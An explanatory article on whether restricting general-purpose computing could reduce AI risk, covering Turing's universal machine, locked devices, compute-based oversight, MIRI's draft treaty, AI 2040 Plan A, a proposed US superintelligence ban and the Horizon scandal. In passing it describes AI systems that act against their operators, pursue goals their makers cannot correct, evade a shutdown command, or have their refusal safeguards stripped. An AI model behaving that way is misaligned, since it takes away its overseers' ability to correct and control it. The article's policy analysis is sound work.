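# Restricting general-purpose computing to reduce AI risk: whether it can be done, and whether the cure would be worse

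## What is general-purpose computing, and how could it be restricted?

A general-purpose computer can run any program that its memory and speed allow, so its purpose depends on its software rather than being fixed by the manufacturer. Laptops, phones, games consoles and data-centre servers all contain one, although many come with software that limits which programs the owner can run. Some proposals for reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would limit who may own powerful computers, what those computers may run, or who may use the strongest tools for programming them. Critics argue that such limits would do more harm than they prevent, or that nobody could enforce them.

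Most people who propose limits want to restrict large AI data centres. Almost nobody proposes restricting personal computers or programming itself, but critics fear that those restrictions would follow. Whether that fear is reasonable depends partly on how computers work.

### One machine, many uses

The theory comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes an imaginary machine that moves along a paper tape one square at a time. For each internal state and each symbol on the tape, a table of rules specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Each table defines one machine, and Turing's first example can only print 0 and 1 alternately for ever.

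Turing then wrote the table as a string of letters and replaced the letters with digits, which gave a 47-digit number describing that little machine. He showed how to design a single "universal" machine that reads such a description from its tape and does, step by step, whatever the described machine would have done. Changing the description on the tape makes the universal machine act as a different machine, without any change to its hardware.

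Electronic computers do the same with their memory. Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* gives the example instruction 6809430217, which means add the number stored at position 6809 to the number at position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The last two digits, 17, specify the operation. The instruction is itself a number, stored in the same memory as the numbers it works on. Computer scientists call this arrangement a stored program. Other instructions send the machine back to an earlier step, either always or only if a certain position holds a zero, so a short program can run a very long calculation.

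The first working machines of this kind were in Manchester. The prototype, the "Baby", ran its first program, which had seventeen instructions, on 21 June 1948, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. Its commercial successor, the Ferranti Mark I, could play games as well as do arithmetic. Dietrich Prinz's program for simple chess problems ran on it in November 1951, and by the summer of 1952 a schoolteacher, Christopher Strachey, had it playing a complete game of draughts. Neither program required rewiring the machine. By contrast, Colossus, the electronic machine that British code-breakers used against German ciphers from 1944, stored no program. Its designers had built it for one kind of code-breaking task, and operators set up each new job with plugs and switches.

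Software can now also turn an ordinary computer into a code-breaking machine. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a much larger one, so anyone who can factor the large number can decrypt the message, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains. *cuda-mpqs* (Heinrichs and Januszewski, 2026), released in June 2026, is a free program that does this factoring on graphics chips. On a consumer graphics card, the RTX 5070 Ti, it factors the 100-digit challenge number RSA-100 in 1 minute 25 seconds. The owner can then close the program and use the same computer as a calculator or to play games. RSA-100 is far too small to protect anything today, since keys in real use have about 2,000 binary digits or more. But graphics chips have also been used to factor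 larger numbers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic factored a number of 896 binary digits using idle graphics chips and the company's AI.

Turing wrote that one computer can do the work of all the others, "considerations of speed apart", if it has enough storage. The exception for speed matters for policy because a machine that can eventually run a program may still take too long to be useful. Heinrichs and Januszewski timed the same code on a 25-watt hobbyist board and on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The board takes 40 minutes to factor RSA-100 and the H100 takes 51 seconds, a difference that is only a nuisance. Their largest job, the 155-digit RSA-155, took about 700 hours of H100 time, spread over 64 chips. At the same ratio, the board would need nearly four years, assuming it had enough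 memory.

### Appliances and locked devices

Some machines have only one function, so nobody needs a rule to prevent other uses. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin built a mechanical tide predictor, and the port of Liverpool used a machine of the same type until the 1960s.

Much of what shops now sell as appliances consists of complete computers with extra software that detects unapproved programs and blocks them. The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow made this point in a talk to a hackers' congress, *The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011). A legislator can ban hands-free phones from cars, he observed, and the cars will still be cars, because the phone is one feature among many. The ability to run a spreadsheet can't be removed from a computer in the same way, because engineers do not know how to build a machine that runs every program except the ones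 somebody dislikes. Doctorow's example of a restricted computer was the Nintendo 3DS, a handheld games console that checked whether anyone had altered its built-in software and disabled itself if so.

A *locked device* is a computer that runs only software approved by someone other than its owner. The usual method is to put a cryptographic mark on each approved program. Doctorow calls the software that enforces this "spyware", which fits some of his cases better than others. Sony hid software on 6 million music CDs that interfered with customers' computers, whereas people who buy a games console mostly know that it plays only approved games. In both cases, the full computer is still there underneath. Whoever approves the software can change what the device does after the sale, and anyone who breaks the lock gets a general-purpose machine.

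### How AI uses computing power

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. *Training* is the computation that sets those numbers by adjusting them over huge quantities of text, images or other data. *Inference* is the computation that runs the finished model, for example to answer a question. A single training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but models produce a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judge in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference uses most of the computing power devoted to AI, and they cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 90% of its workload.

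Frontier training is easier to restrict than inference because it happens in a small number of places, which a government can find. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with adequate hardware can download this *open-weight* model and run inference on it anywhere.

*AI chips* are processors built for the large matrix calculations involved in training and running AI models. Sastry and colleagues use the term only for high-end data-centre chips, not gaming cards. The two are closely related, since researchers began training AI on graphics chips around 2010 and the specialised chip industry grew from that work.

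A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a number with a decimal point, and the computation used in a training run is measured in total FLOPs. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. "FLOP per second" measures a chip's speed. The *H100-equivalent* measures computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, converts each chip by comparing its rated speed in 8-bit operations with the H100's 1,979 trillion per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about two-thirds of an H100. At its rated speed, one H100 would take about 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand would take 58 days, and longer in practice because chips do not sustain their rated speed. A hobbyist with one good card therefore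 cannot practically train a frontier model, even though Turing proved that a general-purpose machine can in principle run any program.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world total in operation at that date at roughly 16 million. These figures will soon be outdated, because the capacity that manufacturers add doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page updated in November 2026. The same page estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The H100-equivalent is also a crude unit, because it ignores memory and the speed of communication between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an Epoch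 AI index that includes both, while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The risks and the five levels of restriction

The limits are meant to reduce two kinds of risk. *Misuse* means people using AI to do harm; Sastry and colleagues list mass surveillance, large-scale influence operations and biological weapons. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting against the intentions of the people who run them; the worst outcome on the same list is human disempowerment or even extinction. A measure that helps with one risk may be useless for the other. For example, checking customers' identities might keep a would-be poisoner from using a model, but it does not prevent a law-abiding laboratory from losing control of its own system.

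Restrictions could apply at five levels.

| What the rule limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | The United States bars sales of leading AI chips to Chinese organisations |
| Consumer hardware | A government requires a licence to buy a gaming graphics card above a certain speed |
| What software a device may run | A regulator requires every software-controlled radio to be a locked device |
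| Programming tools | A law reserves the strongest AI coding agents for licensed users |
| Research or knowledge | A law forbids people to tell others how to defeat a copy-protection program |

The licences for graphics cards and for coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct programs from instructions in ordinary language) are invented examples. Sastry and colleagues describe the chip ban, which dates from October 2022. According to Doctorow, the US telecoms regulator once invited comments on the radio rule, and the ban on sharing knowledge came from copyright laws that followed a 1996 treaty.

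People on both sides take arguments about one row of this table and apply them to another, where they may not hold. Universality, for example, means that no one can make a general-purpose computer that runs every program except one. This is a serious problem for rules about what devices may run, and for rules about tools, since a compiler or a coding agent is also software. It is hardly a problem for the chip ban. A country without H100s still has universal computers, but too few fast ones to train a large model in reasonable time, which is what the ban is meant to achieve.

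Sastry and colleagues use the same contrast to argue for targeting chips. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, only a handful of firms make them, and a large cluster uses a conspicuous amount of electricity, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. If this is right, it supports limits on data-centre hardware, but it is also a reason to expect little from limits on software or knowledge.

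Privacy objections are strongest for consumer computing, where enforcement would mean watching what people do on their own machines. Partly for this reason, Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from any controls. Controls on large-scale computing raise more concern about concentrated power, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of computing power outside China, and a licence for large-scale use could entrench them. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of their own approach.

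The levels are logically separate, but political pressure could extend restrictions from one to the next. Sastry and colleagues concede that consumer chips are becoming powerful enough to serve purposes the export rules were supposed to block. On the RSA-100 test, the gaming card took only 1.7 times as long as the H100, though the test understates the H100's advantage in frontier training, which needs thousands of chips working together. Critics have in mind the pattern Doctorow describes in copyright law: a rule fails, its supporters conclude that it did not go far enough, and a broader rule follows. Some people already expect this process to end with restrictions on programming itself. A participant in *The ITC Wars*, an online forum thread, predicted that governments might ban any software not written by a rule-following AI. The friends who heard this laughed, and the thread shows only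 that some people have this fear. The same writer also thought that ordinary computers might one day run programs dangerous enough to threaten humanity, the same worry that leads others to ask for restrictions.

### The dispute

Critics argue that restricting computing would do more harm than the AI risks it targets, and that it could not be done. Doctorow makes both claims about general-purpose computers as a whole. The abstract of the 2011 talk, reproduced in Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning*, predicts a world where "everything we do to make things better only makes it worse". On feasibility, Doctorow calls the generality of computers "an iron law of nature" in *Dead canary in the coalmine*.

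The two claims need separate answers. A restriction could work perfectly and still be worse than the danger, if it gave a government or a company control over everyone's machines. It could also fail and do little damage. The claims are even in some tension, since an unenforceable rule will not have the same effects as an enforceable one. Doctorow avoids this tension by arguing that the attempt itself does the harm, because the authorities install the surveillance and the forbidden program circulates anyway. That position is coherent, but it grew out of a fight over copied music and films, where the harm to be prevented was small. Doctorow admitted in 2011 that some future programs would be frightening, but did not try to say how frightening they would have to be to change the answer. The iron law also covers only what a machine can run, not how many people could get a fast enough machine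 or would break the law to use one.

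## Which limits on computing have been proposed to reduce AI risk, and why?

Most people who want to limit computing for safety accept that a general-purpose computer can run any program. Their case depends on speed, because training a frontier model in a practical amount of time takes thousands of specialised chips. They argue that a government that tracked those chips could identify a dangerous training run in advance and stop it.

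The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the danger of human extinction from AI, has made this case in most detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody writes an AI's behaviour line by line, and that nobody can inspect its weights to predict what it will do in a new situation, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. They fear that developing AI this way will produce *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, with goals that its makers did not choose and cannot correct. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

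Scher and colleagues want governments to act before training because training needs a large building full of chips, while the finished model is a file and much harder to contain. They concede that nobody could now stop people from using the open-weight models already in circulation. If one of those were dangerous, governments would have to police inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, either, so a rule that waited for a dangerous ability to appear could come too late.

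### Why chips are the target

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in AI chips, mostly on a production process that perhaps two or three plants can run. A single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues also say that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, which is a slight overstatement. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts Nvidia's share of total computing capacity at a little over 60%, with Google and Amazon holding much of the rest. Inspectors would still have only a few companies to cover. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), TSMC's chief executive has said that the company's output of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, limits supply more than electricity does. Anyone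 supervising a few factories would therefore know roughly how much new computing capacity existed.

Large clusters are also hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained an estimated $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Satellite images help find large sites, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats them as one method among several.

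Inspectors who have found a cluster must work out what it is doing. With the algorithms of 2025, training a large model needs much faster connections between chips than running one does, so operators could wire a data centre with slow cables that let its chips answer users' questions but not train a large model. Methods like this are immature, but the idea of checking on developers through their computing power has support outside MIRI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising points at which to do so. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology.

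### A treaty to stop frontier training

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would keep AI at about its present level for as long as safety research takes, possibly decades. The United States and China would lead it, because if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only six months. Either country could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the inspections.

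The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave training below 10²² FLOP free of oversight. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit all its code and data in advance, wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and use only techniques on an approved list. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Models that predate the treaty could receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. Developers already exceed these limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low figure to allow for improvements in training methods.

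The chip rules support the training rules. Within 120 days, every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under inspection. Chips form a group if they share a site, if fast enough cables connect them, or if they work on one job together. A group of 16 H100s, the largest that could go undeclared, running at half its rated speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for reporting a training run, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban.

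Under the proposed treaty, private owners would keep their chips. Big data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into larger centres and use them remotely. Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun the jobs that operators had declared. Chips might also carry switches that would let the treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, disable them remotely if nobody could verify compliance. Chips that inspectors could not check would stay off, and factories whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

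Researchers have been reducing the computation needed to train a given model about threefold a year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough, and these limits would stop working. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They would instead ban research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing such work, but research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, keeping track of where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations.

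Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. But they also estimate that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and they admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware. The clause meant to keep home computers free of monitoring is therefore also the hardest to enforce.

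Another of the treaty's assumptions now looks weaker. The treaty mostly leaves the use of existing models alone because, in August 2025, its drafters saw no clear sign that just running those models could bring superintelligence much closer. They wrote that governments would have to control inference too if AI could substantially automate AI development. According to the magazine Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research and development. By the drafters' reasoning, a treaty signed now would probably have to be more intrusive than theirs.

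### A slowdown instead of a halt

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published its alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes good decisions and China behaves as the group expects it would. The two countries pause training, then resume it under shared rules and raise a common ceiling on AI's abilities until the mid-2030s. They then hold the ceiling at about the level of top human geniuses and use AI systems at that level to work on safety.

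In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, gives the reasons for not stopping altogether. He argues that arms treaties tend to collapse after a few decades, that some chips will go uncounted, and that better hardware will eventually let a university laboratory do dangerous training. The group would rather use the time well than try to make the pause last.

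Alexander lists the chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a reply to critics who say the plan would create such a state. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt them at any time, and cruder switches would be used until that technology is ready. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would be expected to destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them.

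By the plan's own estimate, the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of large sites. Epoch AI counted roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 240,000. If they all ran at half speed in one network, they would perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI treaty allows, in about 70 minutes, though in practice they would be scattered among many owners. The AI Futures Project cares mainly about the share of chips that stays hidden, because it calculates that a hidden project with so few chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters too, so a government that shares their view of the danger should not be reassured by the 98.5% figure.

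Plan A would also end the training of new open-weight models after 2030, because a secret project could use a strong open model to speed up its own research, and because anyone can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Nobody would search people's computers for older models. In exchange, companies would have to publish their research methods, so that other firms with enough chips could build comparable systems. The ban may be negotiable. In a comment on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan wrote that it "would still work OK without the open-weights ban".

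The two plans take nearly opposite positions on publishing research. The MIRI draft would ban publishing better ways of training general-purpose AI, because it treats any advance as dangerous. Plan A would force companies to publish theirs, because its authors worry as much about one company or government getting far ahead in secret. They still want some limits on research. In the discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, one of them mentions limits on algorithmic progress as part of the regulation.

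Plan A would restrict consumer hardware only as a contingency. It estimates that linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers would provide enough capacity to train one frontier model. No country could do that in secret today, but someone might gather enough devices unnoticed if production doubled. If that looked likely, governments might cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or have them redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. At present growth rates production would double in the mid-2030s, and an economic boom driven by AI could make that happen sooner. Plan A defends tradable permits as the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate, and Alexander stresses that buyers would pay a tax at most and would not need a licence, but the redesign would still change what an ordinary person's computer can do.

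### A ban defined by what AI can do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Act defines forbidden AI by its abilities, and the sponsors' summary mentions no number of chips or FLOP. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that superintelligence includes any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The MIRI draft uses the word only for AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so the Act would apply much earlier in AI development.

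Advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and would supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

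The most disputed clause concerns "precursor" traits. Writing in Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, beginning with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one. Schlangen objects that AI already in use has these traits. The sponsors themselves said when they announced the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

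Schlangen is probably right about what the wording covers. Whether that is a flaw depends on the sponsors' aim. If they want to stop the leading laboratories now, they would naturally choose a definition that fits those laboratories' current models. The word "possess" is harder to defend, because someone who keeps an open-weight model on a home computer might be committing a crime if that model could automate AI research. Neither MIRI's treaty nor Plan A goes that far, since both leave existing open-weight models alone.

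A definition based on ability also has a timing problem. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit AI by what it can do, and they use FLOP only because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Under the Act's ban alone, a forbidden system could be identified only after someone had built it. Prevention would therefore depend heavily on the pause on advanced development.

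Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Sanders has also tried to limit data centres rather than AI's abilities. In March 2026 he introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI.

### Chip rules already in force

The United States already regulates AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. In January 2026 the Trump administration added conditions as part of a policy of selling certain chips there. According to Alexander, chipmakers must check their customers' identities as a bank would, and show that those customers check the identities of their own customers. Chipmakers must also vouch for physical security where the chips end up, and send chips to an independent laboratory to confirm that they are no faster than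 reported. Customers must promise not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without informing the US government.

A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

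Alexander thinks the January rules go a substantial part of the way to Plan A. The two involve similar paperwork, and the rules show that a government can impose identity checks along a chip supply chain without much public notice. However, export rules don't slow American laboratories. They may keep a rival state from misusing AI, but they offer little protection against an American developer losing control of its own system.

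### How far the proposals reach

Most of the clauses concern data centres, but each of the three larger proposals reaches at least one other level of restriction.

| Level | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | US chip rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | Inspection of every group above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, inspection and remote halting | Pause on advanced AI; export controls | Customer checks and licences |
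| Consumer hardware | Large collections of gaming cards may count; controls on sales of modern chips to non-members | Production cap or redesign if output is set to double | None in the sponsors' summary | None known |
| What software a device may run | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | No new open-weight models after 2030 | No possession of AI with a "precursor" trait | Notice to the government before disclosing some models' weights |
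| Programming tools | None | None | Would cover a coding agent able to automate AI research | None known |
| Research or knowledge | Ban on research into better training methods and AI chips, including teaching and publishing | Limits on algorithmic progress; compulsory publication of methods | None in the sponsors' summary | None known |

No proposal in the table would require a license for compilers or debuggers. The only programming tools the Act would affect are coding agents, because they are also AI systems. A government can restrict them without a new treaty, as the United States did when it temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026.

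The most confusion has been over whether the limits would cover consumer hardware. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggested that international monitoring might begin above eight of the most advanced graphics processors (GPUs) of 2024. Some readers took this to mean eight gaming cards and imagined police raiding enthusiasts' homes. Defenders of the book called this a straw man. The chips cost around $30,000 each and go into data centres, and the figure is the threshold for monitoring, not a limit on how many chips a person may own. A later draft by Scher and colleagues sets the threshold at sixteen H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They write that nobody would exceed it with a few old games consoles.

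One drafter of the treaty text that accompanies the book expected the treaty to control the desktop GPUs that Nvidia sells for AI work, which are often within a factor of three of its data-centre chips on most measures. The gap between an H100 and the best consumer cards is probably less than tenfold. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to the treaty's technical body.

If a good gaming card has between a tenth and a third of an H100's speed, it would take about 50 to 160 cards to pass the limit. The draft also counts memory, and 41 cards with 32 gigabytes each would exceed its ceiling of 1,280 gigabytes. A person with two or four cards would be well below both limits. An internet café or a university computer room might exceed them, because chips that share a site can count as a group. The draft also asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent,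 which could include an order for a handful of top gaming cards. The technical body could exempt gaming hardware or lower the limit, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision.

The treaty could affect people more in countries that refused to join. Members would need authorisation to sell them any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, even one unrelated to AI. The clause is meant to stop non-members from building up their own capacity, but phones and laptops have used such chips for years, so on a strict reading it could also make ordinary electronics harder to buy.

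Very occasionally, someone proposes going much further and returning the whole world to computers about as powerful as those of 1985. That would remove the need to tell dangerous chips from harmless ones, but people would lose nearly everything they now do with a computer. The idea has little support even among people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI's draft would let data centres keep running existing models, and Plan A would have the world build more data centres.

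## Would restricting programmable machines leave people dependent on opaque systems?

Under all of these plans, banks, hospitals and courts would go on using software. Critics worry about what happens if only a few people may look inside it. An *opaque system* is one whose workings the people subject to it cannot inspect, test or change. The argument that restrictions would leave people dependent on such systems has four steps:

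1. Society would still run on software.
2. Only licensed people and companies could write or inspect that software.
3. Everyone else would be unable to check, repair or replace it.
4. Errors and abuses would therefore last longer, and the licence-holders would gain power over everyone else.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, since even a return to the computers of 1985 would leave payrolls running on programs. The second step is a prediction, and most proposals for reducing AI risk would not make it come true. A cap on data-centre chips, for example, does not stop anyone from examining the software in a cash machine. The argument applies to rules that lock ordinary devices or reserve programming tools for approved users, and the people who developed it had such rules in mind.

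### From debuggers to locked devices

The fullest treatment of the second step is a short story, *The Right to Read*, which the programmer Richard Stallman published in February 1997. The story is set in 2047, when every electronic book contains a monitor that reports who reads it. Readers can skip the monitor with a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and examining or skipping its instructions. Ordinary readers start doing this, a judge rules that skipping monitors has become the main use of debuggers, and the debuggers' developers go to prison. Programmers still need debuggers, so vendors sell numbered copies to people with a licence. Students may use one only for class exercises, behind a special firewall, and one student is in prison for having his own.

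The authorities in the story set out to protect books, not to ban programming. They ban debuggers because people could use these general-purpose tools to get round the rules on books. A rule about AI could spread in the same way. If a government banned some type of model from home computers and enforced the ban with software, people could use debuggers to get round it, and officials would have a reason to restrict debuggers too.

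Twenty-nine years later, anyone can still download a debugger for free. Stallman was more accurate about devices. In later notes on the story, he discusses secure boot, a check that stops a PC from starting an operating system that lacks an approved signature. He complains that PCs for Windows 10 carry only Microsoft's key, which gives Microsoft control over what else the owner can install. That control is looser than in the story, since Microsoft signs start-up code for the main versions of Linux and most PCs let the owner turn the check off. He also mentions that in 2009 Amazon remotely erased thousands of copies of George Orwell's *1984* from its customers' e-readers.

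In the 2011 talk on general-purpose computers, Doctorow argued that owners should be able to see which processes are running on their machines and stop the ones that work against them. His example was a school district near Philadelphia that gave students laptops with hidden surveillance software and photographed them thousands of times, sometimes while they were asleep or undressed at home. He also expected to need a hearing aid one day, which would be a computer inside his body, and he wanted to be sure that nothing it did would be hidden from him. This argument is stronger than Stallman's because it doesn't require users to read code. Many people can open a list of running programs and close one, though few can use a debugger.

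Doctorow took a different line in a January 2026 Guardian essay, predicting that AI companies would fail and arguing that in the meantime they would persuade employers to replace workers with systems that cannot do the work. If AI is that weak, restrictions would prevent no catastrophe, and any dependence they created would bring no benefit in return. People who want limits on AI expect it to become far more capable, so the essay will not persuade them. The argument about dependence does not rely on AI being weak, because people can also depend on an opaque system that works well.

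In his 2008 book *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain explained why people might accept locked devices even if no law required them. He called these devices "tethered appliances", meaning products that only their vendors or selected partners can easily modify. In one of the book's examples, a US court ordered a company to switch off the recording function in video recorders that customers already had at home. In another, the FBI used a car's built-in emergency system to listen to the people inside. The authorities could do this because the supplier still controlled the device after selling it.

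In *The Future of the Internet* (Zittrain and Hundt, 2008), Zittrain called the iPhone, a locked device, "beautiful and brilliantly engineered". *Zittrain's Future of the Internet Reviewed* (Internet Governance Project, 2008) notes that he conceded that the openness that made the internet innovative also brought viruses and organised cybercrime, and that he feared these threats would push people towards locked devices. In *Law and Technology*, Zittrain (2009) described the period of freely programmable PCs, which began with the Apple II in 1977, as an anomaly.

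A critic at the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, answered that this was a false choice because locked and open devices could exist side by side. On the whole they have, and many people now own a phone that runs only approved apps and a laptop that runs anything. But both kinds exist because the law permits them, and a rule requiring every device to be locked would end the coexistence the critic relied on.

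People have also given up control for convenience. Chromebook laptops keep their owners' files on Google's servers. *Not a war on computing*, a reply to Doctorow from the local digital-rights group EFF-Austin, points out that someone who loses a Chromebook can buy another and log in. Much of today's dependence on opaque systems arose this way, before anyone proposed restricting computers to make AI safer.

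### Horizon

The last two steps of the argument are claims about how people find and correct faults in software. The British Post Office affair is the best-known case in which they failed to do so for years. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, had to use Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When Horizon showed more cash than a branch actually held, the Post Office treated the difference as a real loss, demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted.

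According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There were only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon was first used in 1996. The Post Office itself brought 736 prosecutions over 15 years, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*.

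The law on computer evidence changed at about the time the system arrived. A 1984 act required prosecutors who used such evidence to show that the computer was operating properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office complained to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, that its prosecutions might fail on this technical requirement. In 1997 the commission recommended repealing the requirement, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

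Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the threshold for rebutting that presumption is low in principle, and that once a defendant meets it, the prosecution must prove the system's reliability to the criminal standard. But the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the records that contained the evidence of a fault. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters also lacked the computing and accounting skills to find faults in the system.

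Lawyers for Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked several times for more disclosure about the system, according to infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*. She was convicted and went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that defendants like her were "inevitably unable to discharge that improper burden". It added that each successful prosecution had seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable, so the fault became harder to challenge the longer it went on.

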